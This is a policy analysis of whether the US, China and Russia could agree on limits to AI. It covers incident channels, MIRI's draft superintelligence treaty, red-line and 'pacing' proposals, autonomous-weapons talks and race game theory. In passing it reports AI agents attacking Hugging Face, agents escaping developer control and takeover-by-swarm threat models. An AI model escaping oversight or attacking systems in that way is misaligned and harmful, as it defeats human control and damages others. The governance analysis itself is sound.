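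The hotline did come before the limits, but that doesn't show it led to them. The missile crisis frightened both governments, and that fear could explain both the hotline and the test ban. Limits also don't always follow a hotline. China and the United States agreed on a line between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008, but they still have no agreement limiting the size of either country's nuclear arsenal.

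The Cold War record is more useful as a standard for the channel itself. An annex to the 1963 memorandum specified the cable routes and the equipment at each end, and the line opened about ten weeks after the signing. Seven weeks after the September summit, the AI channel was not yet operational, which is not a long delay by itself. The lack of any published annex is more worrying. The superpowers also took eight years after setting up the line to agree which accidents they had to report, and frontier AI is changing much faster than missiles did.

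McGuire's objection is a strong argument against treating the dialogue as the first stage of a treaty. It does little to weaken Singer's more limited proposal, because shared tests and a working line of communication would be worth having even if no further agreement followed.

### What the deal would leave alone

Even if a narrow deal worked perfectly, OpenAI or DeepSeek could still train a model of any size, as quickly as it could afford to. Neither company would have to show its tests to the other country before using a new model internally. Governments could keep developing AI for espionage, cyberattacks and any military task short of a "major" operation. Other countries would have no obligations under the deal.

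Both governments may find a narrow deal attractive. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), thinks Washington wants to manage AI risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Beijing has similarly offered safeguards that would not slow AI development.

The omission matters most to people who think the main danger is a frontier system that its developer can't control. Shared tests might reveal the danger before release, but the developer could ignore the result, and the system might already be in use inside the company. The incident channel would help only after something had gone wrong. It could keep China from mistaking an escaped American agent for an attack, but the company would still have to find a way to stop the agent.

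## The case for a binding treaty on frontier AI

Some researchers think that the main danger is the training of frontier models itself, which a narrow US–China deal would not restrict, and that only a binding limit on training would help. They argue that a limit is in each country's own interest, because whichever country won the race would have built something it couldn't control. They don't expect Washington or Beijing to accept a limit as a favour to the other.

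The most demanding version of this case comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. In November 2025, its staff published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. Leading companies are trying to build artificial superintelligence and may succeed soon. The term here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, whereas Trump's "super intelligence" covers AI in general.
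2. Developers don't write a model's goals by hand. The goals emerge from training, and nobody can yet reliably read or correct them.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals could permanently disempower or kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it.
4. A limit therefore costs each power only a prize that it couldn't have kept.

The conclusion follows if the first three steps are right, but governments don't seem to accept the third. Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" makes sense only if the winner stays in control. A government could also accept the whole argument and keep racing, hoping to stop just before the dangerous point. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can predict a new model's abilities before training it, so nobody knows where that point is. Their case also doesn't require certainty, since they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable.

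### Three proposals

MIRI's draft is one of three prominent proposals. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), a campaign that the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched at the United Nations, asks governments to agree on a list of prohibitions. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier", and two months later Amodei (2026) took up their phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Both texts call for the means to slow down together rather than a halt.

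| | MIRI draft | Red lines | Pacing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it would forbid | Training above a fixed amount of compute, and research towards superintelligence | Specific uses and behaviours of AI, still to be chosen | Advancing faster than safety work can keep up |
| Who must join | The United States and China first, then nearly every state | Any willing group of states to begin with | For Amodei, companies first, then democracies, then China if possible |
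| When it would start | Once leaders accept the risk, and before dangerous models exist | By the end of 2026 | For the letter, if slowing down becomes necessary; for Amodei, now |

### MIRI's draft, article by article

Under Article I, parties promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in their territory from doing so. They must also support, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop countries outside the agreement from developing it. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody could safely test for that, any unauthorised development beyond the treaty's limits counts as an attempt to build it.

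Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The council decides by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. In an emergency the head of that body can change the limits alone, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

The main limit, in Article IV, bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That is a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Biden's old executive order, and less than the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. Between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using these models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

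Training runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need permission. Suppose a university in São Paulo wants to train a model with 5 × 10²³ operations, which would occupy 256 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about six weeks. It would first have to show the technical body its code and data. One American and one Chinese inspector, both present in the data centre, would then have to approve the run in writing. The university could use only training methods from an approved list, and the technical body could order a pause if the model began to show worrying abilities.

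MIRI's cap is so low that it wouldn't work without Russia, unlike a cap on today's largest runs. The Russian supercomputer Chervonenkis could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about two months.

Article V would require every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to move within 120 days to a declared site open to inspection. Governments would update their registers of these chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. The threshold is low enough that a small hidden cluster wouldn't be much use, since 16 H100s running at full capacity would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

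That protection would weaken if training methods kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, and 16 chips could train it in nine days. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general AI models more capable. Governments would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and rewards for whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative, and they estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

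If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. They could then escalate to other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work, which seems to allow sabotage and perhaps air strikes on data centres. Scher and colleagues note that chips are easier to disable when they are in a few known places. The restrictions could last for decades, until researchers had built up a record over many years of solving the problem of control.

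Scher and colleagues propose reaching the full treaty in stages, starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, so their plan is compatible with a US–China incident channel. But they warn that delay would make the treaty harder to design. The draft restricts training and mostly leaves people free to run existing models. That works only if governments halt development before anyone has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm simply by running. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did limited damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. If he is right, a treaty written now would also have to control how people run models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more intrusive.

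### Red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has much broader support than MIRI's draft. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and several senior Chinese academics. Z.ai, a Chinese frontier AI company, signed as an organisation. The call is easier to sign because it doesn't endorse any particular red line. The campaign gives examples, such as bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on releasing AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction, and on developing systems that humans can't shut down immediately. It leaves the final list to scientists and diplomats.

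Most of these examples restrict what people do with a model or what the model may do, so a company could train a model of any size as long as it met those restrictions. This would cost industry much less than MIRI's compute cap. However, a developer may discover that a model violates a restriction only after building it, which is why MIRI prefers to limit compute.

The wording of each line would also matter. Take a ban on AI that can copy or significantly improve itself "without explicit human authorization". Leading companies already use AI to help build its successors. If a manager's general approval counted as authorisation, the ban would change almost nothing, but if people had to approve each improvement, it would slow every leading laboratory.

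The campaign says a treaty needs clear prohibitions, a reliable way of checking them and an independent body to oversee it. National regulators would license advanced systems and punish violations. The campaign asks governments to reach agreement by the end of 2026, but the steps it suggests for that date are more modest. Either a UN resolution would invite negotiations or a group of ministers would open them. The year is almost over, and the closest the United States and China have come to an agreement is their 2024 affirmation on nuclear weapons, which covers one of the examples.

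### Pacing the frontier

The employees' letter appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). By this they meant AI systems doing the research that leads to better AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing down if it ever becomes necessary. The request is modest, but employees rarely ask a government to help restrain their own employers.

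Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) identified the companies' problem in its headline. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but any company that did so alone would lose ground to its rivals. Altman said after the attack that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

In September Amodei argued that it was time to slow down. He cited the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build better AI, which he thought could outpace people's ability to control it. He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to immediately. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with governments helping where the law was an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments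 would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, Amodei would start with narrow agreements with China, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and compulsory testing before release. A "speed limit" on how fast AI improves itself might follow. Negotiators would need to agree on a measure of that speed, which is harder to define than a count of operations.

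Amodei does not support the halt that MIRI wants. In September he wrote, "Pacing does not mean halting model training", and two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that developers can make AI safe if they take enough care, and that an extra year or two would help a great deal. MIRI doubts that anyone knows how to make AI safe. Mowshowitz also wants more than Amodei offers. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he called Anthropic's standard "woefully inadequate".

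Amodei thinks a catastrophic swarm could be possible within a year. But according to The Indian Express, he also argues that widening the US lead over the next three to five years would make it easier to negotiate limits with China. If both estimates are right, the limits would come years after the danger begins. He does say that the steps in his plan need not come strictly in order, and an early deal on testing would narrow the gap a little.

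### Starting without the great powers

If Washington and Beijing refuse, other countries could write a treaty among themselves and try to bring the two in later. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests a "coalition of the willing", perhaps built around countries that already work together on AI through the G7. It cites the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty as proof that middle powers can create binding law while the largest militaries stay outside. Middle powers here are countries such as Japan, Canada, the Netherlands and Brazil, which have wealth or influence but no frontier AI company.

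They do have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips, and South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory used with them. Large markets are another source of leverage. Most users of the leading American AI platforms live abroad, and the European Union can already fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaking its rules on general-purpose models. A coalition could also bring a finished text to the UN and make refusal embarrassing.

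In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes enforcing such rules through a Secure Chips Agreement, which would bar countries without approved regulation of frontier AI from importing advanced chips. But his plan builds on existing export controls, which the United States leads. Without Washington, the coalition would have to use chip restrictions against the country that designs most of the chips.

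The coalition would probably lose that fight. ASML depends on American technology, and Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands depend on American military protection. Japan and South Korea also joined the US-led declaration on secure supply chains in November 2026. The coalition has less leverage over China, because the Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of the country since 2019. An embargo would also work slowly, since American companies would keep the chips they already have.

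Market access is more useful, but it affects sales rather than training. A company shut out of Europe would lose revenue but could still train a dangerous model in Texas and use it internally. Companies inside the coalition would bear costs that foreign rivals avoided, and would lobby their governments to leave.

The mine treaty is also a poor parallel. Every country that joined it gave up its own mines, so each new member made the world a little safer. A cap on frontier training would remove very little danger if only countries that do no frontier training joined. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a better example of how a treaty can draw in more countries, because its members restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that stayed out. But the United States, a leading producer of those chemicals, was one of the protocol's main supporters.

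Scher and colleagues think no agreement is viable without both the United States and China. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* makes a related criticism of Amodei's plan, that an engineered disease or an out-of-control AI system would not stop at the coalition's borders. Middle powers could still do useful preparatory work, such as drafting definitions and testing inspection methods on their own data centres. This would save time if Washington and Beijing changed their minds about an agreement, but would do little to persuade them.

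### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that no great power wants such a treaty. Scher and colleagues admit this but expect the political will to come once leaders understand the risk. The response to Amodei's September essay was discouraging, since neither Trump nor Beijing welcomed a slower pace. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes Trump's refusal to fear of losing ground to China. A treaty that bound both countries would partly address that fear. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is more optimistic and lists Vance and Li Qiang among the leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, but this description goes well beyond what Vance said in Paris or Li proposed in Shanghai.

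Others worry that a treaty would concentrate power. Under MIRI's draft, a university in São Paulo couldn't train a medium-sized model unless both an American and a Chinese official agreed, and Brazil would have no vote on the council that oversees those officials. Countries that refused to join would lose access to large numbers of AI chips. Governments would also have new reasons to watch researchers, which is particularly worrying where courts and newspapers can't restrain the government.

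Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a private company could end up controlling superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people would make the decisions. They would also limit abuse through narrow powers, transparency and exemptions for safe uses such as medical technology. Their comparison should persuade people who think a company could control a superintelligence. It is less persuasive on MIRI's own view, because someone who loses control of a system can't use it to rule anyone. The council could also admit more members, but the United States and China would have to agree to share their power.

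Amodei's plan raises the same worry about companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A pace the leaders agreed among themselves could protect their lead. Amodei's outside evaluators are a partial answer, and in November he called for legislation, which would give elected politicians a say.

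Critics also say that a pause rewards whoever cheats, and all sides accept a version of this. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead. MIRI proposes that each power be able to inspect the other's chips. That addresses secret cheating, but a country could also leave the treaty openly and restart training in its declared data centres. Destroying the chips would, by MIRI's estimate, give the other countries a decade or more to respond, but it would also take away AI services that people already use.

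Finally, many experts doubt that the danger is as great as MIRI believes. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, most gave less than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task, though 38% gave at least 10%. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues reviewed the claims in the employees' letter. They found evidence of rapid progress towards automating AI research, but were less sure how much this would speed up AI progress.

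That uncertainty weakens some of the three proposals more than others. Fist and Khan's employer, the Institute for Progress, recommends that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of checking compliance. Governments would lose little by this if the danger turned out to be small. They would lose far more from a halt lasting decades. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a long halt would probably mean more deaths like his, even with exemptions for medical AI. Scher and colleagues accept such losses because they think the alternative could kill everyone. A government that put the risk at one in a thousand could reasonably support the letter but refuse MIRI's treaty.

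## Have the three powers accepted limits on military AI?

The United States, China and Russia have all agreed to general principles about human responsibility for weapons, but none has agreed to a new binding limit on military AI. Since January 2025, the United States has also voted against texts that mainly called for further talks. Military AI is the best available test of how the three react when other states ask them to accept a limit, because talks about limits on frontier AI have barely begun. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and voted on them at the UN every year since 2023.

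### The talks in Geneva

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. In 2013 its members asked their chair to hold informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons, and three followed between 2014 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal group of governmental experts took over in 2017. The convention's 128 parties work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

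Bans are still possible under that rule. In 1995 the parties adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely, and all three powers later joined it. But armies had little need for blinding lasers, and progress has been much slower on autonomous weapons, which are far more useful to them. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 non-binding principles, one of which keeps humans responsible for decisions to use weapons. At the convention's review conference two years later, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia and the United States were among those that refused.

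In 2023 the parties gave the expert group until 2026 to draft the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. According to the women's peace organisation WILPF, the number of states ready to negotiate a treaty based on the draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70 during one week in March 2026, partly because a group of African states joined. Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76 by September, 70 of them parties to the convention.

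The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, announced that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). They include the United States, China and Russia. Campaigners accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, but none of the three powers blocked it. They could accept it because it created no legal duty.

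The Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the draft. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. About 100 states wanted binding rules, but Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) names the United States, Israel and Russia among the arms producers that opposed them. Earlier in the week, Russian objections over procedure had forced the organisers to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

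The parties reached a compromise on 21 November. The expert group now has two years to "elaborate" an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", although Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the missed opportunity.

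Both reactions are reasonable. The parties had never before agreed to write an instrument on autonomous weapons. But they postponed the question that divides them, and the same governments will be able to block a binding text again in 2028. The talks coincided with the Shenzhen summit, where Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in conversation on human involvement in military decisions. Yet that same week, Trump's diplomats in Geneva were opposing a binding rule.

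### Two tiers, and three objections

Most supporters of a treaty want a two-tier approach that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, but they disagree about which weapons to ban. The ICRC would ban weapons whose effects nobody can predict and weapons that target people directly. It would restrict all others, for example by limiting them to military objectives. Under the expert group's approach, which is based on existing humanitarian law, states would ban weapons that they couldn't use lawfully, such as those unable to tell soldiers from civilians, and would keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the rest.

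Participants disputed the details throughout. Some complained that the draft no longer contained earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will, WILPF's disarmament programme. One delegation wanted to ban every system that doesn't allow meaningful human control.

Russia rejects the need for a new treaty. It says that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons and that each state should decide for itself how to control them. This fits Putin's insistence on national control of AI in general.

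The United States has also long argued that existing law is enough. It prefers the phrase human "judgment" over the use of force, because "control" might imply that an operator must be able to steer a weapon until it strikes. In 2023, under Biden, it nevertheless joined several allies in proposing draft articles with both prohibitions and regulations. The prohibitions largely restated existing law, so the United States conceded very little by accepting this two-tier structure.

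China accepts the idea of a ban and defines the banned weapons so narrowly that hardly any would qualify. In 2018 it said it wanted a short protocol against using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but didn't propose to stop anyone developing them. By its definition, such a weapon has at least five features:

1. It is lethal.
2. No human intervenes in or controls it at any point in its task.
3. Nobody can stop it after launch.
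4. It kills indiscriminately.
5. It learns from its surroundings and extends its own abilities beyond what humans expect.

Suppose an army buys a drone that circles over a front line, looks for anyone carrying a rifle and attacks them without human approval. An operator can recall it at any time. The ICRC would ban it because it targets people. Under the expert group's approach, the army would have to show that the drone can distinguish a soldier from a farmer with a hunting gun, and that a commander has set sensible limits on where and when it flies. China's ban wouldn't cover it, because the operator can recall it. Few armies would want a weapon that met all five of China's conditions, since it might attack its own side and nobody could stop it.

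### The votes in New York

No single state can block a resolution in the UN General Assembly, so votes there show each government's position more clearly, though the resolutions create no binding limits. Resolutions on military AI go first to the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then to the full Assembly.

| Subject and vote | Yes–no–abstain | United States | China | Russia |
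| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, November 2023 | 164–5–8 | Yes | Abstained | No |
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, December 2024 | 166–3–15 | Yes | Abstained | No |
| Autonomous weapons, Assembly, December 2025 | 164–6–7 | No | Abstained | No |
| Autonomous weapons, First Committee, October 2026 | 163 in favour | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| AI in the military domain, Assembly, December 2024 | Large majority in favour | Yes | Yes | No |
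| AI in the military domain, Assembly, December 2025 | 167–5–5 | No | Yes | No |
| AI in nuclear command, Assembly, December 2025 | 118–9–44 | No | Did not vote no | No |

The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* gives the 2023 count. The official record, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), gives the 2024 count on autonomous weapons, and Human Rights Watch (2024) lists China among the countries that abstained that year. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives all three counts for 2025. The figure for October 2026 comes from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

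The United States supported the resolutions on autonomous weapons and on AI in the military domain in 2024 but opposed both in 2025, after Trump returned to office. US diplomats said the military AI resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path of creating a global governance regime" (quoted in Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). Like Kratsios, they objected to centralised control and a loss of sovereignty, and they applied the same objection to control over American troops.

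The Netherlands and South Korea, both US allies, sponsored the resolution. Its main practical result was just an informal exchange of views in Geneva, held from 15 to 17 June 2026 (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The United States was therefore objecting to what such talks might lead to. That worry has some basis, since treaties often begin with informal meetings, but a government that refuses this early will also turn down many harmless discussions.

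The change is also smaller than it looks in the table, because Biden's diplomats voted for talks on autonomous weapons but never supported a binding treaty either. A future president could easily restore the old votes and still refuse a binding limit.

Russia has been the most consistent of the three in opposing limits. It voted against the 2023 UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, arguing that the resolution would undermine the expert group in Geneva. That group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and keeping the subject there suits Russia because it can block CCW decisions, whereas the General Assembly can outvote it.

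The nuclear vote is the hardest to interpret. Mexico proposed the text, in which the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. Britain, France, the United States and Russia voted no. Yet the first three had publicly promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in 2024. Command systems include far more than the launch decision, including the networks that carry warnings and orders. A government could sincerely want a human to decide on a launch and still refuse to let the Assembly set terms for the rest of the system. The no votes are therefore good evidence that these governments dislike outside rules on nuclear systems, but not that they want machines to launch missiles.

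### Declarations outside the UN

Governments have also made political commitments on military AI, the most detailed of which is the US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, formally launched in November 2023. States that endorse it promise to review new weapons for legality, test them properly, train the people who use them and build in ways to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, most of them US allies and partners, but China and Russia had not. An early version included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, which the United States dropped before the formal launch.

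A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost the support of China and the United States, and Russia has endorsed none of its three texts. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at The Hague in February 2023. The hosts hadn't invited Russia. A similar number, including the United States, endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China attended and declined to endorse it. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China did.

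This decline is discouraging because the summit texts required so little. In Geneva, the powers could say that they were protecting weapons they needed. The summit principles were voluntary, so the powers could have endorsed them and kept all their weapons, with at most some embarrassment if they then ignored them.

### Is this the hardest case?

Optimists about an agreement on frontier AI can argue that weapons are a special case. Armies are already using AI in war, and a government that accepted a limit could lose soldiers or territory right away. Mother Jones reports that many drones in Ukraine have software that takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack. Jamming often cuts the radio link at that point, so a rule requiring continuous human control would make the drones miss. Israel used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025, and the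 Pentagon has used AI tools, including Anthropic's model Claude, in the war against Iran.

Fully autonomous attacks are apparently still rare. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but armies have not deployed them widely. Countries could therefore still agree on a treaty before these weapons become common, though each year of fighting gives armies more reason to avoid committing to limits.

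War has led some governments to abandon limits they once accepted. Bjertén and Varella report that Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the Mine Ban Treaty, citing Russia's aggression and their own defence needs. Ukraine tried to suspend its obligations under the treaty. Russia's refusal to accept a new ban in the middle of a war isn't surprising if democracies give up a long-established one when they feel threatened.

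Ukraine's position on autonomous weapons is the best evidence against this explanation. Ukraine is fighting for its survival and depends on drones more than almost any other country, yet it was more open to rules than the United States. It abstained on the 2024 resolution, but a year later it neither abstained nor voted no. At the 2026 review conference it was one of the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї* (2026). Ukraine may hope that a protocol would not restrict its own drones, or may want to please European partners who favour a treaty.

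The timing also counts against the battlefield explanation. Russia and the United States refused to negotiate a treaty at the review conference in December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and well before AI-guided drones became common there. Battlefield use didn't cause their refusal, though it has probably hardened it.

A better reason to treat frontier AI differently is that the danger is more widely shared. An autonomous drone that works as intended harms the enemy, whereas an escaped frontier model could harm the country that built it. Among military subjects, nuclear command comes closest to this shared danger, because a false alarm could destroy both sides. It is also where the United States and China have come closest to a clear written principle. But a principle about one use of AI supports the narrow deal more than it supports a cap on training.

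Civilian and military AI are also hard to separate, as the Pentagon's use of Claude shows. Governments that refuse limits on military AI would recognise that a cap on frontier training would also limit what their armies can later use. They could ask for an exemption for military models, but that would let a laboratory train a model of any size under a defence contract.

Votes on civilian AI don't show that the powers are more willing to accept limits in that field. On 25 November 2026 another UN committee approved a Russian draft on non-military AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union objected. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the sponsors wanted to widen access for developing countries and prevent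 a monopoly by a few companies and states. Like Putin's earlier proposals to Russia's partners, the text would spread the technology rather than limit it.

The military record is a better guide to some countries and kinds of agreement than to others. Russia's conduct in Geneva is a strong reason not to negotiate limits on frontier AI in any body that needs Russia's consent, but a US–China deal wouldn't need it. The US explained its 2025 vote mainly as an objection to governing AI through the UN, and that objection applies almost equally to frontier AI. It is weaker evidence about a bilateral deal, which Trump seems to dislike much less.

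China's record is the easiest of the three to misread because Beijing rarely votes no. Its five conditions for banning a weapon are a useful guide to how it might negotiate over frontier AI. It could readily agree to ban models that escape human control, then define such models so narrowly that no laboratory would have to change its plans.

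## Do the powers' interests leave room for a bargain?

A simple model suggests that the United States and China could both gain from jointly holding back on AI, even if the risk of catastrophe were fairly low. In the model, though, each would gain more by cheating unless the risk were very high or the other side would probably notice. This suggests that the usual argument against a bargain is about half right. That argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing to build the most powerful AI whatever the other does, so both race even if both would prefer that neither did.

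### A race between equals

In a simple model with invented numbers, two equally capable states each choose whether to race or hold back. Winning is worth 100 points. If both race, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that destroys the prize and makes each state lose 100 points. Otherwise, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, and that risk falls to p/2 because only one state is rushing. If both hold back, slower and safer progress gives them 40 points each.

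If both states race, each can expect to gain 50(1 − p) from the prize and lose 100p to catastrophe, for a net payoff of 50 − 150p. If only one races, it gains 100 with probability 1 − p/2 and loses 100 with probability p/2, for an expected payoff of 100 − 100p. Its rival gets no prize but still suffers in a catastrophe, so its expected payoff is −50p.

| What a state and its rival do | Expected points for the state | p = 0.02 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.7 |
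| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both race | 50 − 150p | 47 | 35 | −55 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 100 − 100p | 98 | 90 | 30 |
| It holds back, the rival races | −50p | −1 | −5 | −35 |
| Both hold back | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Both states would rather hold back together than race together if the chance of catastrophe, p, is above about 0.07, because the payoff from racing together, 50 − 150p, is then less than the 40 each gets from holding back together. But a state that trusts its rival to hold back can still do better by racing until p reaches 0.6, where its payoff, 100 − 100p, falls to 40. Between about 7% and 60%, both states gain from a deal, but each can gain more by breaking it while the other complies.

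A penalty can remove the temptation to cheat. Suppose a state loses another 100 points if the other side catches it cheating. At p = 0.1, cheating brings 90 points minus 100 times the chance of detection, which is worse than honesty when that chance exceeds 50%. At p = 0.3, a 30% chance is enough to remove the gain, so inspection can be less reliable when the race is more dangerous. With a penalty of only 50, though, a state certain to be caught cheating at p = 0.1 would still get 40 points and be no worse off than an honest partner.

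The thresholds depend heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be. In the model, a catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good, an assumption few people who fear extinction would accept. If a catastrophe subtracted 900 points, mutual restraint would beat a mutual race once p reached about 0.01, and cheating would no longer be advantageous once p reached 0.12.

The incentive to race also depends on whether a second racer adds to the danger. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, assumes that it doesn't, since one uncontrolled system would be enough to ruin everybody. If a lone racer in the invented model runs the full risk p, a state stops gaining from cheating on a partner who holds back when p reaches about 0.3 instead of 0.6, though it would still race if it expected the other to. States in this position need reassurance more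 than threats. Game theorists call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the others.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argue that the real race is a trust dilemma like this one. They may be right about a complete loss of control. For more ordinary dangers, such as companies skipping tests to keep up with each other, two racers are probably more dangerous than one, and the prisoner's dilemma fits better.

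### Where race models come from

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In this model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses how careful to be. Being careful slows a team down but makes a disaster less likely if that team wins.

The formula gives a 50% chance of disaster when two teams think losing is as bad as a disaster, skill matters no more than cutting corners, and nobody knows how good any team is. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. But if the two teams think losing is only half as bad as a disaster, they take every precaution and the risk falls to zero. Making defeat seem less bad can therefore reduce the danger even without a treaty.

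Armstrong and his coauthors also found that the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when the two hostile teams know each other's skill, because a close follower then has a reason to take risks and the leader has to respond. This seems to count against an agreement that depends on openness, but the teams in their model can't make agreements.

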